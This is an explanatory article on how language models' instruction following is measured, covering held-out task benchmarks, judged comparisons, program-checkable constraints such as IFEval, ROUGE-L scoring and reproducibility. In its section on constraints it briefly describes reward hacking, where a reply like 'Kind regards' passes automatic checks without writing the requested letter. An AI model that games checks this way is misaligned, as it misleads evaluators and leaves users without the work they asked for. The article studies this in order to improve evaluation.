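# Measuring instruction following in language models: unseen tasks, user-style requests and checkable constraints

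## What does it mean to measure whether a model follows instructions?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to give the response that a written instruction asks for. Chat assistants depend on it because their users say what they want in ordinary sentences. Researchers measure it in three main ways. Some test a model on kinds of task that its developers kept out of its training. Others collect requests like those of real users and ask people, or other models, to judge the responses. A third group writes prompts with conditions that a short program can check. The resulting scores are all called measures of instruction following, but each method examines a different part of what a user asked for.

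### From predicting words to doing what the user asked

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, high for "all" and low for "of". To produce text, the model picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. It learns these probabilities in pretraining by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, while a training procedure adjusts it after each wrong guess.

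A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the model's response is a continuation of that text. A likely continuation is often also a useful one. For example, after "Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:", the most likely next word is "Charles", because many web pages contain questions followed by their answers.

But a likely continuation can also fail to do what the prompt asks. Jurafsky and Martin reprint two examples from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. The prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." A prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences produced another prompt, about explaining the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described the same problem, saying that GPT-3 might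 continue a request with more requests of the same pattern. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reports his explanation that GPT-3 predicts how the text would continue if it were on a random webpage. On a webpage listing essay topics for children, one topic could plausibly be followed by another.

Neither failure shows that the model lacked the necessary knowledge of French or astronomy. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that its later training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users could bring out only with carefully built prompts. Its reason is that this training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, which leaves little room for teaching anything new. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to the training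 objective, since predicting the next word of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A test of what a model can do with careful prompting may therefore be a poor predictor of what it does when a user simply asks.

Instruction tuning is the usual remedy. Developers take a pretrained model and train it further on a large collection of instructions, each paired with a good response. One example pairs a request to translate "No tenía lavandería" into English with the response "It didn't have a laundry facility." The model still learns by predicting the next word, but training corrects only its predictions of the response, not of the instruction. The goal extends beyond the tasks in the collection, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as learning to follow instructions in general.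 Many developers add further training stages. OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning GPT-3 on responses that people had written, then training it on people's rankings of its own responses. Axios reports that InstructGPT answered the moon-landing prompt by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

Saying that a model follows an instruction means only that its response satisfies the instruction, which an evaluator judges by comparing the two. Jurafsky and Martin warn that words such as "understand" and "intend" imply a kind of agency that a language model may not have, and none of the three methods needs these words.

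### The request and its constraints

Suppose a tenant types, "Write to my landlord about the broken heating. Stay under 120 words and end with 'Kind regards'." *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a prompt into a request and constraints. The request is the task, here writing to the landlord about the heating. The constraints are the conditions the response must also meet, here the word limit and the closing words. On this account, a model follows the instruction only if it answers the request substantively and meets every constraint.

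A response can do the task but break a constraint, or the reverse. A clear, courteous letter of 150 words answers the request but exceeds the word limit. A response of just "Kind regards" stays well under 120 words and ends exactly as the tenant specified, but it doesn't tell the landlord about the heating. Evaluators recognized this distinction early. Ouyang and colleagues asked people rating model outputs one yes-or-no question about whether the output failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and a separate one about whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction.

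Some of what the tenant wants appears in neither part. The prompt doesn't include the date the heating failed, so if the model writes that the tenant has had no heat for three weeks, it has invented a fact, and the tenant may end up signing the letter. Ouyang and colleagues call such expectations implicit intentions, giving truthfulness as an example, and distinguish them from the explicit intention of having an instruction followed.

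The line between request and constraint is partly a matter of choice. "About the broken heating" could count as part of the task or as a condition on the letter's content, and the grammar fits either reading. The word "instruction" is used even more loosely. In the survey by Lou, Zhang and Yin (2024), *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, an instruction may be a whole paragraph, with a title, a definition of the task and a list of things to avoid. In Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, which introduced the benchmark IFEval, a "verifiable instruction" is a single constraint, in the sense used above, such as a word limit. So when two papers report how often a model follows instructions, the instructions they count may differ greatly in size.

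### Three tests of one letter

One evaluator might want to know whether a model can handle a kind of task it was never trained on. The developers tune the model on summaries, translations and quiz questions, but not on letter writing. The evaluator then gives it the tenant's instruction, without sample letters. If the model writes the letter successfully, that counts as cross-task generalisation. Lou and colleagues contrast this with conventional machine learning, in which a system trains on many examples of one task and can then handle only new examples of that task.

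The landlord letter is hardly a new task if complaints to shops and notes to employers stay in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin explain that evaluators therefore group similar tasks and withhold the whole group, as they do with Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of some 1,600 tasks. Scoring is commonly automatic. A program might measure how much the wording of the model's letter overlaps with that of a letter a person wrote beforehand. Jurafsky and Martin class such measures as proxy metrics, convenient but imperfect, since a fine translation could share no words with the reference translation. Similarly, a good letter could open with "My radiators are cold" or "I am writing to report a fault".

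User-aligned evaluation tests whether the model serves people who send requests like the tenant's. A judge reads two letters, one from the model under test and one from a fixed baseline, and picks the better one. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins over many prompts. The judge may be a person or, as in the benchmark AlpacaEval, another language model. Judges can also grade each letter separately.

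One letter might be flat but correct, at 118 words, while the other says plainly what the landlord should do but exceeds the limit, at 131. A judge has to weigh the better letter against the broken limit, and the verdict alone does not show how the judge weighed them. The judge is also not the tenant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own work, since their raters had not written the prompts and might interpret a prompt differently from what its author intended.

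A program can check verifiable constraints without anyone reading the letter. It splits the text at the spaces, counts the pieces and compares the count with 120, then checks whether the letter ends with "Kind regards". IFEval works this way, with 25 types of constraint. The check is quick and doesn't depend on taste, but it covers only conditions that a program can decide. Zhou and colleagues mention "write with a funny tone" as an instruction whose standard is unclear, and a tenant's request for a polite but firm letter would pose the same difficulty.

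Even simple conditions can be hard to check. Zhou and colleagues concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable. In their example, a model puts the required closing phrase in bold, and the formatting marks cause a simple text comparison to fail. In the landlord letter, a signature is a likelier problem. Most people sign their name beneath "Kind regards", and a strict program would fail a letter with a signature, although the tenant would probably want one. Passing a bad response is a more serious error. The two-word response "Kind regards" passes both checks because, as Yoon and colleagues point out, programs of this kind test only whether the constraint holds, not whether the response answers the request.

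### Where the instructions come from

The three families differ in where their instructions come from, as well as in whether they score responses with a reference answer, a judge or a program.

Tests on held-out tasks mostly use datasets that researchers built for other purposes. Jurafsky and Martin describe turning these datasets into instructions either by filling templates with the data or by reusing the guidelines written for paid annotators. The resulting tasks reflect researchers' interests. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a paper on training models with instructions they generate themselves, notes that the tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions lean towards classification, which means choosing a label for a text.

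People who use a model want other things from it. Ouyang and colleagues labelled 45.6% of the prompts that customers submitted to OpenAI as open-ended generation and 3.5% as classification. A request for the landlord letter would be ordinary among those prompts.

For verifiable constraints, the check comes before the instruction. Zhou and colleagues chose constraints they thought were easy to verify or common in real applications, then added them to base prompts such as a request for an essay. A benchmark may therefore include a 120-word limit because words are easy to count, whereas a tenant writing to a landlord might set the same limit because the landlord doesn't finish longer messages.

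The source of the instructions also limits who or what can score the outputs. Besides research tasks, *REFINE-AF* tested models on 252 instructions written with users in mind. These required such varied expertise that the paper's authors considered both automatic metrics and ordinary crowd workers unsuitable, so they rated the outputs themselves on a four-level scale, using reference answers.

Still, many evaluations fit more than one of these categories. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes FollowBench, which adds up to five constraints to a starting instruction, step by step, and scores some items by rule and others with a model. The landlord letter might be given first its word limit, then its ending, then a polite tone, and only the tone would need a model to judge it. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) extends the idea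 of unseen test material to constraints with IFBench, a benchmark that tests models on new checkable constraints. The same paper describes InFoBench, which splits an instruction into single constraints and has a model judge each one.

Zhou and colleagues instead sorted earlier work into human evaluation, model-based evaluation and quantitative benchmarks. They consider human evaluation slow, expensive and prone to inconsistency, and model-based evaluation only as good as the evaluating model. They write that every type has drawbacks but name none for quantitative benchmarks, which they describe as standardised and scalable.

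Zhou and colleagues' division is a good guide to what an evaluation costs, but a weaker guide to what its score covers. It separates human and model judges even when they read the same two letters and answer the same question about them. It also groups very different tests under "quantitative benchmarks", where the paper cites work on instruction tuning next to a paper on GPT-4 and the bar exam. A bar exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and a model could do well on it and still exceed the tenant's 120-word limit. Grouping evaluations by their instructions as well as their scorers keeps such tests apart. It also puts human and model judges in one group, which hides real differences between them.

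### Granularity and reproducibility

The granularity of a score, meaning how small a unit it describes, matters whichever method produced it. A win rate describes a whole model, and the landlord letter is one of the many comparisons behind it. An average over all letter-writing prompts describes a task. A grade for this particular letter describes a response, and "length met, ending missed" describes single constraints. Evaluators can combine fine scores into coarse ones, but they cannot recover the fine scores from a total. The choice of unit also changes the number. A letter that keeps to 120 words but wrongly ends with "Yours sincerely" scores zero if the evaluator requires all constraints to be met, and one half if each constraint counts separately.

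Reproducibility is how closely a second team would match the original score by running the same evaluation. This definition follows *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, a notice from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which defines reproducibility as a different team obtaining the measurement "with stated precision" using the same procedure and measuring system. The notice swapped ACM's earlier meanings of "reproducibility" and "replication", so older papers may use the terms the other way round.

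This definition is hard to apply to commercial language models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) observes that repeated studies of them may fit neither of ACM's terms, partly because the models change between studies. A model judge raises the same difficulty because it is part of the measuring system. If its provider updates it, the second team is no longer using the same system.

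"The same score" can also mean more or less. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes three standards:

- Bitwise replay requires identical output. The second team's model would have to produce the same landlord letter, character for character.
- Task-level reproducibility allows the wording to differ as long as the outcome stays within a set tolerance. Two different letters would do if both met the tenant's conditions.
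- Statistical reproducibility asks only that overall figures, such as the share of prompts a model passes, agree within a declared interval over repeated runs.

The statistical standard is the relevant one for most comparisons of models, because a model that picks its words by probability may write a different letter each time it gets the same instruction. This variation affects every method, even a word-counting program that always gives the same result for the same letter. Human judges add variation of their own, which is why Zhou and colleagues call human evaluations "not objectively reproducible".

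An evaluator wants both properties because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a developer retrains a model and its overall score rises by two points. If repeated runs of the unchanged model differ by three points, the rise may be due to chance. Even if the rise is real, the developer cannot tell from a score for the whole model whether the letters have become clearer or have only started ending with "Kind regards".

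## How does a test on unseen tasks work?

Four projects in 2021 and 2022, Natural Instructions, FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, developed most of the method for testing models on held-out tasks, which are tasks absent from a model's training. The projects differ in which tasks count as held-out and in how they score answers.

### From new examples to new tasks

A conventional system learns one task and faces only new examples of it. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) write this as M(x) = y, where the model M turns an input x into an output y. The model needs no instruction because the task is the same for every input. Mishra and colleagues call success on new examples instance-level generalisation.

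For a test across tasks they add a term:

M(I_t, x) = y

Each task t has a written instruction, I_t, that describes it. The model is trained on one set of tasks, T_seen, and tested on another, T_unseen, with no task in both. A developer might train a model on grammar checking and question answering, then ask it to sort questions by type. The model has had no training examples of question sorting, so it must work out what to do from I_t.

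Such a test needs many tasks with good instructions. Mishra and colleagues found them in nine existing datasets whose creators had paid crowdworkers to write or label text. The creators' guidelines usually had several steps, and Mishra and colleagues made each step a separate task. From QASC, a question-answering dataset, they got tasks for combining facts, writing a question, answering it and writing a wrong answer. The resulting dataset, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks and 193,000 examples. People could follow the instructions easily, and independent annotators who worked through 240 of the examples were right more than 96% of the time.

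Mishra and colleagues then trained BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, it scored 13 out of 100 without the instructions and 32 with them. Training on more tasks helped only the models that received instructions. That makes sense, because an input alone often doesn't show what the task is, and the same passage could call for a question, an answer or a deliberately wrong answer.

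The score also depended heavily on which tasks stayed in training. When Mishra and colleagues held out only the QASC question-writing task, BART scored 56 on it. When they held out all 13 question-writing tasks, it scored 17 on the group. The gap probably arose because BART had trained on twelve other question-writing tasks before the first test and none before the second. A difference in difficulty between the tests is a less likely explanation, because GPT-3, which they used without further training, scored 33 on both. Both tests count as "unseen" under the formal definition, which requires only that the training and test tasks don't overlap.

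### Where one task ends and another begins

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tested FLAN, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, tuned on 62 public datasets. They sorted the datasets into twelve clusters by type of task and counted a dataset as unseen only if training included nothing from any cluster it belongs to. This rule is stricter than that of some earlier researchers, who treated a dataset as unseen if that particular dataset was missing from training. Under the earlier rule, a model could be trained on one collection of film reviews and tested on another, doing the same task both times.

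Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The RTE dataset, for example, includes a pair of sentences about weapons in Iraq. The first reports that searchers have yet to find any weapons of mass destruction there, and the second reports that such weapons have turned up. The second doesn't follow from the first, so the right answer is no. Before testing FLAN on RTE, Wei and colleagues removed every inference dataset from its training. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to inference.

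This rule takes a lot of compute because each cluster under test needs a separate model trained without that cluster. FLAN's scores for natural language inference and translation therefore come from two different models, both called FLAN.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained a single model, T0, and held out four types of task at once. These were inference, sentence completion, and working out who or what a pronoun refers to and which sense of a word a sentence uses. They chose inference because most people can do it without being taught, and they held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to inference. They also checked that the test data had not leaked into the pretraining text.

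Sanh and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between tasks are "fuzzy". The datasets that other researchers had grouped as a single commonsense reasoning task range from grade-school science to American cultural norms and do-it-yourself instructions. Sanh and colleagues mostly grouped datasets by task format rather than by the skill required, which they call an imperfect heuristic. Two tasks with different formats can therefore fall on opposite sides of the split even if they draw on the same knowledge.

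Whether a task is unseen also depends on the version of the model. Sanh and colleagues trained a variant of T0, called T0++, on more datasets, which left only inference and some tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of difficult tests, unseen. The same sentence-completion test can therefore measure generalisation in T0 but ordinary learning in T0++.

### Super-NaturalInstructions

By 2022 the largest of these collections covered only about a dozen types of task. In *SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded Natural Instructions to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, in 55 languages. They issued a public call, and 88 contributors submitted tasks through the code-sharing site GitHub. Some tasks came from existing datasets and others from the intermediate steps of crowdsourcing projects. A few were artificial, such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

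Each submission first went through automatic checks, such as one for duplicate examples. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instructions, usually over four to six rounds, until they agreed that an average speaker of the language could do the task by following the instructions. For the English tasks, crowdworkers also read the instructions and pointed out typos and unclear wording.

Every instruction has the same three parts:

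- The definition explains in full how to get from the input to the output. It averages 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 in FLAN.
- Positive examples show inputs with correct outputs and a short explanation of each. A task has 2.8 of them on average.
- Negative examples show incorrect outputs, again with explanations. The average is 2.4.

Under the definition for RTE, the model should answer "1" if the first sentence clearly entails the second and "0" otherwise. The pair about weapons in Iraq is the positive example. In another task, the model has to choose between options A and B, and the negative example is the answer "(A)", with an explanation that the parentheses make it wrong. One-line prompts rarely include such details, and a model can get them only from the instruction or its examples.

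For the test set, Wang and colleagues picked 12 categories by hand, containing 154 tasks. In six of them the answer is usually a label or a single word:

- textual entailment (another name for inference)
- cause-and-effect classification
- coreference resolution (the pronoun task)
- dialogue act recognition
- answerability classification (whether a passage contains the answer to a question)
- word analogy

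The other six ask for longer text or for words taken from the input:

- overlap extraction
- keyword tagging
- question rewriting
- title generation
- data-to-text (putting structured data into sentences)
- grammar error correction

Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 examples per task, for a total of 15,310. Of the 154 tasks, 119 are in English and 35 in other languages, and the two groups have separate scores. The textual entailment category has 27 tasks, four of them from a single dataset, while the overlap extraction category has two, so an average over the whole test reflects entailment far more than overlap extraction.

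Tasks of different types can still come from the same source dataset. Winogrande, for example, supplies both pronoun questions and sentences for rewriting, so training on one of these tasks would expose a model to the sentences in the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also dropped every training task that shared a source dataset with any test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English test.

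Their test is easier than those of FLAN and T0 in one respect. Its standard prompt contains the task definition and two correctly solved examples, whereas the main results for FLAN and T0 come from prompts with an instruction and no solved examples. The task is still absent from training. Wang and colleagues measured how much the examples help, using a version of their model with 3 billion parameters. It scored 45.0 when they trained and tested it with definitions alone, 52.4 with one example added and 54.3 with two.

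### Choosing an answer or writing one

Sanh and colleagues tested T0 on the four held-out types of task using rank classification, rather than having it write out its answers. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each permitted answer as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. For the pair about weapons, the program compares "yes" with "no". The model can't go wrong by rambling or giving a third answer, because the program considers only the permitted answers.

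Wei and colleagues point out a flaw in this procedure. A model may divide its probability among many ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "correct" and "it does". "Yes" can then have a lower probability than "no" even though agreement is more probable overall. To fix this, they listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification prompt. For tasks without a fixed set of answers, such as translation, FLAN generates free text.

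The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Sanh and colleagues report T0's median score over all the prompts they had for a dataset, and the spread. They also ran GPT-3 on RTE with ten differently worded prompts. One was the prompt for which GPT-3's developers had reported 63.5% accuracy. It gave 58.8% in this test, and the other nine gave a median of about 53%, little better than chance. Wei and colleagues report both FLAN's average over its prompts and its score with the prompt that worked best on a development set. Their best-known result, that FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither saw solved examples, uses the best prompt.

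Wang and colleagues had their models write every answer, including the one-word ones, and gave them no answer options except those in the instruction. They consider this more realistic, and it is closer to what a user sees. But it requires a way to score free text, so they used ROUGE-L.

### How ROUGE-L works

Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), designed the measure for summaries, which were very expensive to judge by hand. It looks for the longest common subsequence of two texts, meaning the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call the length of that series LCS. If the reference answer has m words and the model's answer has n, then:

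recall R = LCS / m

precision P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

Recall is the share of the reference that the model reproduced, and precision is the share of the model's answer that matches the reference. The number β sets the balance between them. With β = 1 they count equally, and the formula becomes F = 2RP / (R + P). If a task has several acceptable answers, the model gets the score for the closest one.

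Suppose the reference is "no" and the model replies "no it is not". The longest common subsequence (LCS) is "no", so its length is 1. Recall is 1/1 and precision is 1/4, which gives F = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The reply is correct but loses 0.6 for its three extra words. In general, a reply of n words that contains the one-word reference answer scores 2 / (n + 1). For summaries, Lin chose a very large β, which makes only recall count, and the same reply would then score 1. A reply of "false", which means the same thing here, would score 0 on either setting.

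The measure has the opposite weakness with longer texts, where a wrong answer can earn a good deal of credit. Lin compares two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" reverses the meaning but still scores 0.5, because it shares the two-word sequence "the gunman". Wang and colleagues mention a similar problem in grammar correction, where a model can score highly by copying the faulty sentence unchanged, since most of it is already right.

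They nevertheless found that average ROUGE-L scores over many answers agree well with human opinion. For each of 60 English tasks, they showed crowdworkers ten pairs of answers, each with one answer from a model and one from the dataset, and counted how often the workers rated the model's answer at least as good. Across the systems they compared, this figure had a correlation of 0.998 with the ROUGE-L score, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the classification categories, ROUGE-L also had a correlation of 0.970 with accuracy.

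These correlations support using ROUGE-L to rank systems whose averages are far apart. They are much weaker evidence that it scores single answers correctly, because errors such as the 0.4 for "no it is not" can cancel out in the averages or affect every system alike. The correlations also come from a few systems from 2022, and a later model that habitually explains its answers would lose points that those systems did not.

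### What the first results were

Wang and colleagues trained their own model, Tk-Instruct, by tuning Google's T5 on the 757 training tasks. Their results, in ROUGE-L points out of 100, were:

| Method | English (119 tasks) | Other languages (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copy the output of a demonstration | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, without instruction tuning (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 | – |
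| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| mTk-Instruct, the multilingual version (13 billion) | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 | – |
| Estimate from supervised training | 74.3 | 94.0 |

The two copying methods show how much a system can score without doing the task. Copying the output of a solved example works about as well as guessing, and it earns 28.5 points on the English tasks because so many answers come from a short list of labels. The estimate at the bottom, 74.3 in English, comes from a model that Wang and colleagues trained directly on up to 1,000 examples of each test task, so it is a conventional test of the M(x) = y kind. The useful range in English runs from about 28.5 to 74.3. Tk-Instruct covers 73% of that distance, InstructGPT 52% and T0 only 8%. In the other languages, copying an example's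 output scores 50.3, so GPT-3 and InstructGPT barely beat a method that doesn't use the question.

The headline result was that Tk-Instruct outperformed InstructGPT, a model about sixteen times its size. The comparison isn't quite even. Tk-Instruct had been trained on hundreds of tasks in exactly the format of the test, with a definition followed by examples, and InstructGPT had not. But InstructGPT may have been trained on some of the test tasks, which Wang and colleagues could not check because OpenAI had not released its training data. To save money, they also tested InstructGPT on only 20 examples per task.

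The effect of format is easiest to see in T0. Sanh and colleagues found that T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, but on Super-NaturalInstructions it scored almost 13 points below GPT-3. The tasks were different, the models now had to write their answers, and the prompts were longer and included solved examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the style of the prompts caused the reversal. Mishra and colleagues had already found a similar one. With full instructions, their small BART model beat GPT-3 by 32 to 24, but when they deleted the negative examples from the prompt, GPT-3 won by 44 to 35. A ranking of models on unseen tasks therefore holds for one way of presenting those tasks. The next section covers whether a high score even shows that a model used the instruction.

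### More tasks rather than more examples

These projects also examined what makes a model better at tasks outside its training, and most of the evidence points to variety in the training tasks. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on one to seven clusters of tasks and tested it on three others. Its average score on those three rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh.

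Wang and colleagues extended the curve much further, to all 757 of their training tasks. Tk-Instruct's score rose log-linearly with the number of tasks over this range, so each doubling added roughly the same number of points. Adding more examples of the same tasks helped far less, and the score stopped improving at about 64 examples per task. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. The "large" T5 model scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, close to the 48.4 that the bigger 3-billion-parameter version scored after training on 128.

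Real datasets make it hard to isolate the cause, since a new task also brings new topics and vocabulary. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this by using an artificial task. Each instruction was a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model had to apply it to a longer string. They kept the training set at a million examples and varied only the number of different rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, although they had thousands of examples of each rule. Models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to do so, and the change came abruptly at around 400.

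In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained models only on rules with a particular kind of regularity, such as strings in which each letter repeats several times. These models could apply new rules with the same regularity, but had zero accuracy on less regular ones. Training on a mix of three kinds of regularity fixed this. As with BART's question-writing tasks, a model could succeed on unseen rules close to its training and fail completely on more distant ones. The models were tiny and the task had nothing to do with language, so the threshold of 400 rules shouldn't be applied to chat assistants.

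Two of the projects got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that tuning versions of FLAN with 8 billion parameters or fewer made them worse at unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up all their capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw improvement in a T5 model with only 3 billion parameters. They suggest that the results differ because T5, unlike FLAN, was pretrained to fill in missing words, and because their prompts were more varied than FLAN's. None of these papers tests the two explanations separately.

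### Held-out tasks in 2025 and 2026

The English test from Super-NaturalInstructions is still in use. *REFINE-AF* tested models on its 119 tasks in 2025, using the definitions without any solved examples. The paper compares a new method for having a model write its own training instructions with an older one, Self-Instruct, and follows Self-Instruct's evaluation procedure. The average scores were low. With 15,000 generated instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored 6.16 after training with the new method and 6.04 with the old one, compared with the 28.5 that copying a demonstration had scored in 2022.

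The breakdown by category suggests that long replies could be the reason. All the models scored above 30 on grammar correction, where the reference is a whole sentence, but only about 2 on textual entailment, where the reference is a single label. By the formula above, a correct label inside a 99-word reply scores 0.02, or 2 out of 100. Long replies would therefore produce these scores even if many of them contained the right answer. Wrong answers would produce them too, and ROUGE-L cannot distinguish the two cases. This makes a difference of a tenth of a point between training methods hard to interpret.

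Other recent projects use the collection but change the test. In *SkillSmith*, Dery, Tjandra and colleagues (2026) trained a model to take the stored results of training on two tasks and produce settings that adapt another model to a third. They needed new tasks with a known relation to old ones, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro combine pairs of tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions into tasks that require both skills. Wei and colleagues had removed related tasks from training to make their test fair, whereas Dery and colleagues study that relation and test how well a model can combine skills it already has.

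Not every paper that uses Super-NaturalInstructions tests models on unseen tasks. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained and tested models on the same 15 of its tasks to study how training on several tasks at once can harm performance on each. Their ROUGE scores therefore measure generalisation to new instances of those tasks. *SUPERNOVA* (2026) turns Natural Instructions into training material for reinforcement learning and tests for gains on reasoning benchmarks. It calls some of these benchmarks unseen because they weren't used to select the training data, which is a looser condition than excluding a whole type of task from training.

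Agents, models that carry out long jobs by using software, are also tested on unseen tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) trains agents on jobs that span several software environments, then tests them on new combinations of those environments. An agent succeeds only if it meets every requirement of the job, and training raised the success rate on new combinations for all three sizes of model. The paper also measures how similar the wording of each test instruction is to that of the training instructions, and compares the gains at different levels of similarity. Treating novelty as a matter of degree avoids having to decide where one type of task ends and the next begins. But this method relies on similarly worded instructions requiring similar work, and a request to delete a file can be worded much like a request to restore one even though the work is different.

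## Does success on an unseen task show that the instruction was followed?

A model can solve an unseen task without using the instruction. In the notation of the last section, a held-out test is meant to measure M(I_t, x) = y, where the answer depends on both the instruction and the input. But a model that uses only the input, as in M(x) = y, gets the same score whenever the input reveals the task. For example, two sentences followed by a choice of "yes" or "no" look like an inference question. Solved examples in the prompt and a list of permitted labels make the task even easier to recognise.

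A correct answer satisfies its instruction, but it does not show what the model would have done with the same input and a different instruction. Instruction following requires task competence, and it also requires the response to change when the instruction does. A benchmark that gives each input only one instruction cannot distinguish the two abilities.

Some items reveal more than others. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, point out that a factual answer might fit both "answer the question" and "summarize the passage". They measure how much an instruction matters by comparing it with K other plausible instructions for the same input:

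TSS = log [ p(Y | I, X) / average of p(Y | I_k, X) ]

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the output Y, given the input X and either the true instruction I or an alternative I_k. A score near zero means the output would be about as likely under the other instructions. Kadasi and colleagues use the score to select training examples, but it also matters for testing, because a correct answer to a low-scoring test item would be weak evidence that the instruction played any part.

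### Wrong instructions, right answers

The most direct check is to spoil the instruction and see whether the score falls. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, did this with RTE, the inference dataset that includes the pair about weapons in Iraq. They wrote more than 30 templates of five kinds:

- Instructive templates describe the task properly, for example by asking whether the first sentence justifies the second.
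- Moderately misleading templates ask for a related task, such as judging whether the second sentence paraphrases the first.
- Extremely misleading templates ask for something unrelated, such as whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray remark between the sentences, such as one about boiling bonito flakes.
- Null templates add no text at all.

The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. In most experiments they first received 4 to 256 solved examples. All learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, though null templates generally worked far worse. The examples could explain much of this result, because a model that has seen 32 solved inference problems may not need a description of the task.

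The results without examples are stronger evidence that a model can succeed without following the instruction. T0++ was instruction-tuned on more datasets than any other variant of T0, but none of them were for inference tasks. It scored 78% on inference with a proper instruction, and also 78% when the template asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences are grammatical, so answering that question correctly would mean always saying "yes", which is the right label for only 52.7% of the pairs. T0++ scored 72% when a remark about Middle English inflections replaced the instruction.

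T0++ did not ignore its prompts altogether. As a group, the instructive templates gave significantly better results than each of the other kinds. Webson and Pavlick also consider whether models understand instructions but don't comply with them. They reject this as a full explanation because a model that disregarded every prompt would do equally well with all of them. The 78% result shows only that a model can score highly on an unseen task with the wrong instruction.

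The words the model had to answer with mattered more than the template's description of the task. After 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant that. A 3-billion-parameter T0 learned faster from a misleading question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper instruction with "cat" and "dog".

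### Training with less of the instruction

Instruction tuning might still teach models to use instructions, even if models can sometimes manage without them. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested this on Super-NaturalInstructions by removing most of the task definition during both training and testing. For example, one task gives a story with two possible middles and asks which makes the story incoherent. Its simplified definition was just "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks without a fixed set of labels, they deleted the definition entirely.

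A T5 model with 770 million parameters did almost as well with the simplified definitions as with the full ones. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lost a little more, falling from 59.2% to 56.6% accuracy on classification and from 48.8 to 45.7 ROUGE-L on the other tasks. However, the prompts still contained one or two solved examples, so a model without a definition could see what kind of output the task required. The experiment therefore shows that definitions add little when examples are present, not that models cannot use definitions.

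Kung and Peng then kept the definitions but replaced the examples in the training prompts with ones that had the right format but wrong answers. When tested with correct examples, models trained on wrong examples did almost as well as models trained on correct ones, as long as training included no more than 50 instances per task. With 200, training on correct examples gave a slight advantage. Wrong examples in the test prompts lowered scores, mainly on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?", so the models got some information about the task from the examples.

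Much of the early gain from tuning came from learning the answer format. With one training instance per task, T5's classification accuracy rose from 12.8% to 43%, while the share of its replies that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%. With 200 training instances per task, T5 reached 52%, so it learned more than the format.

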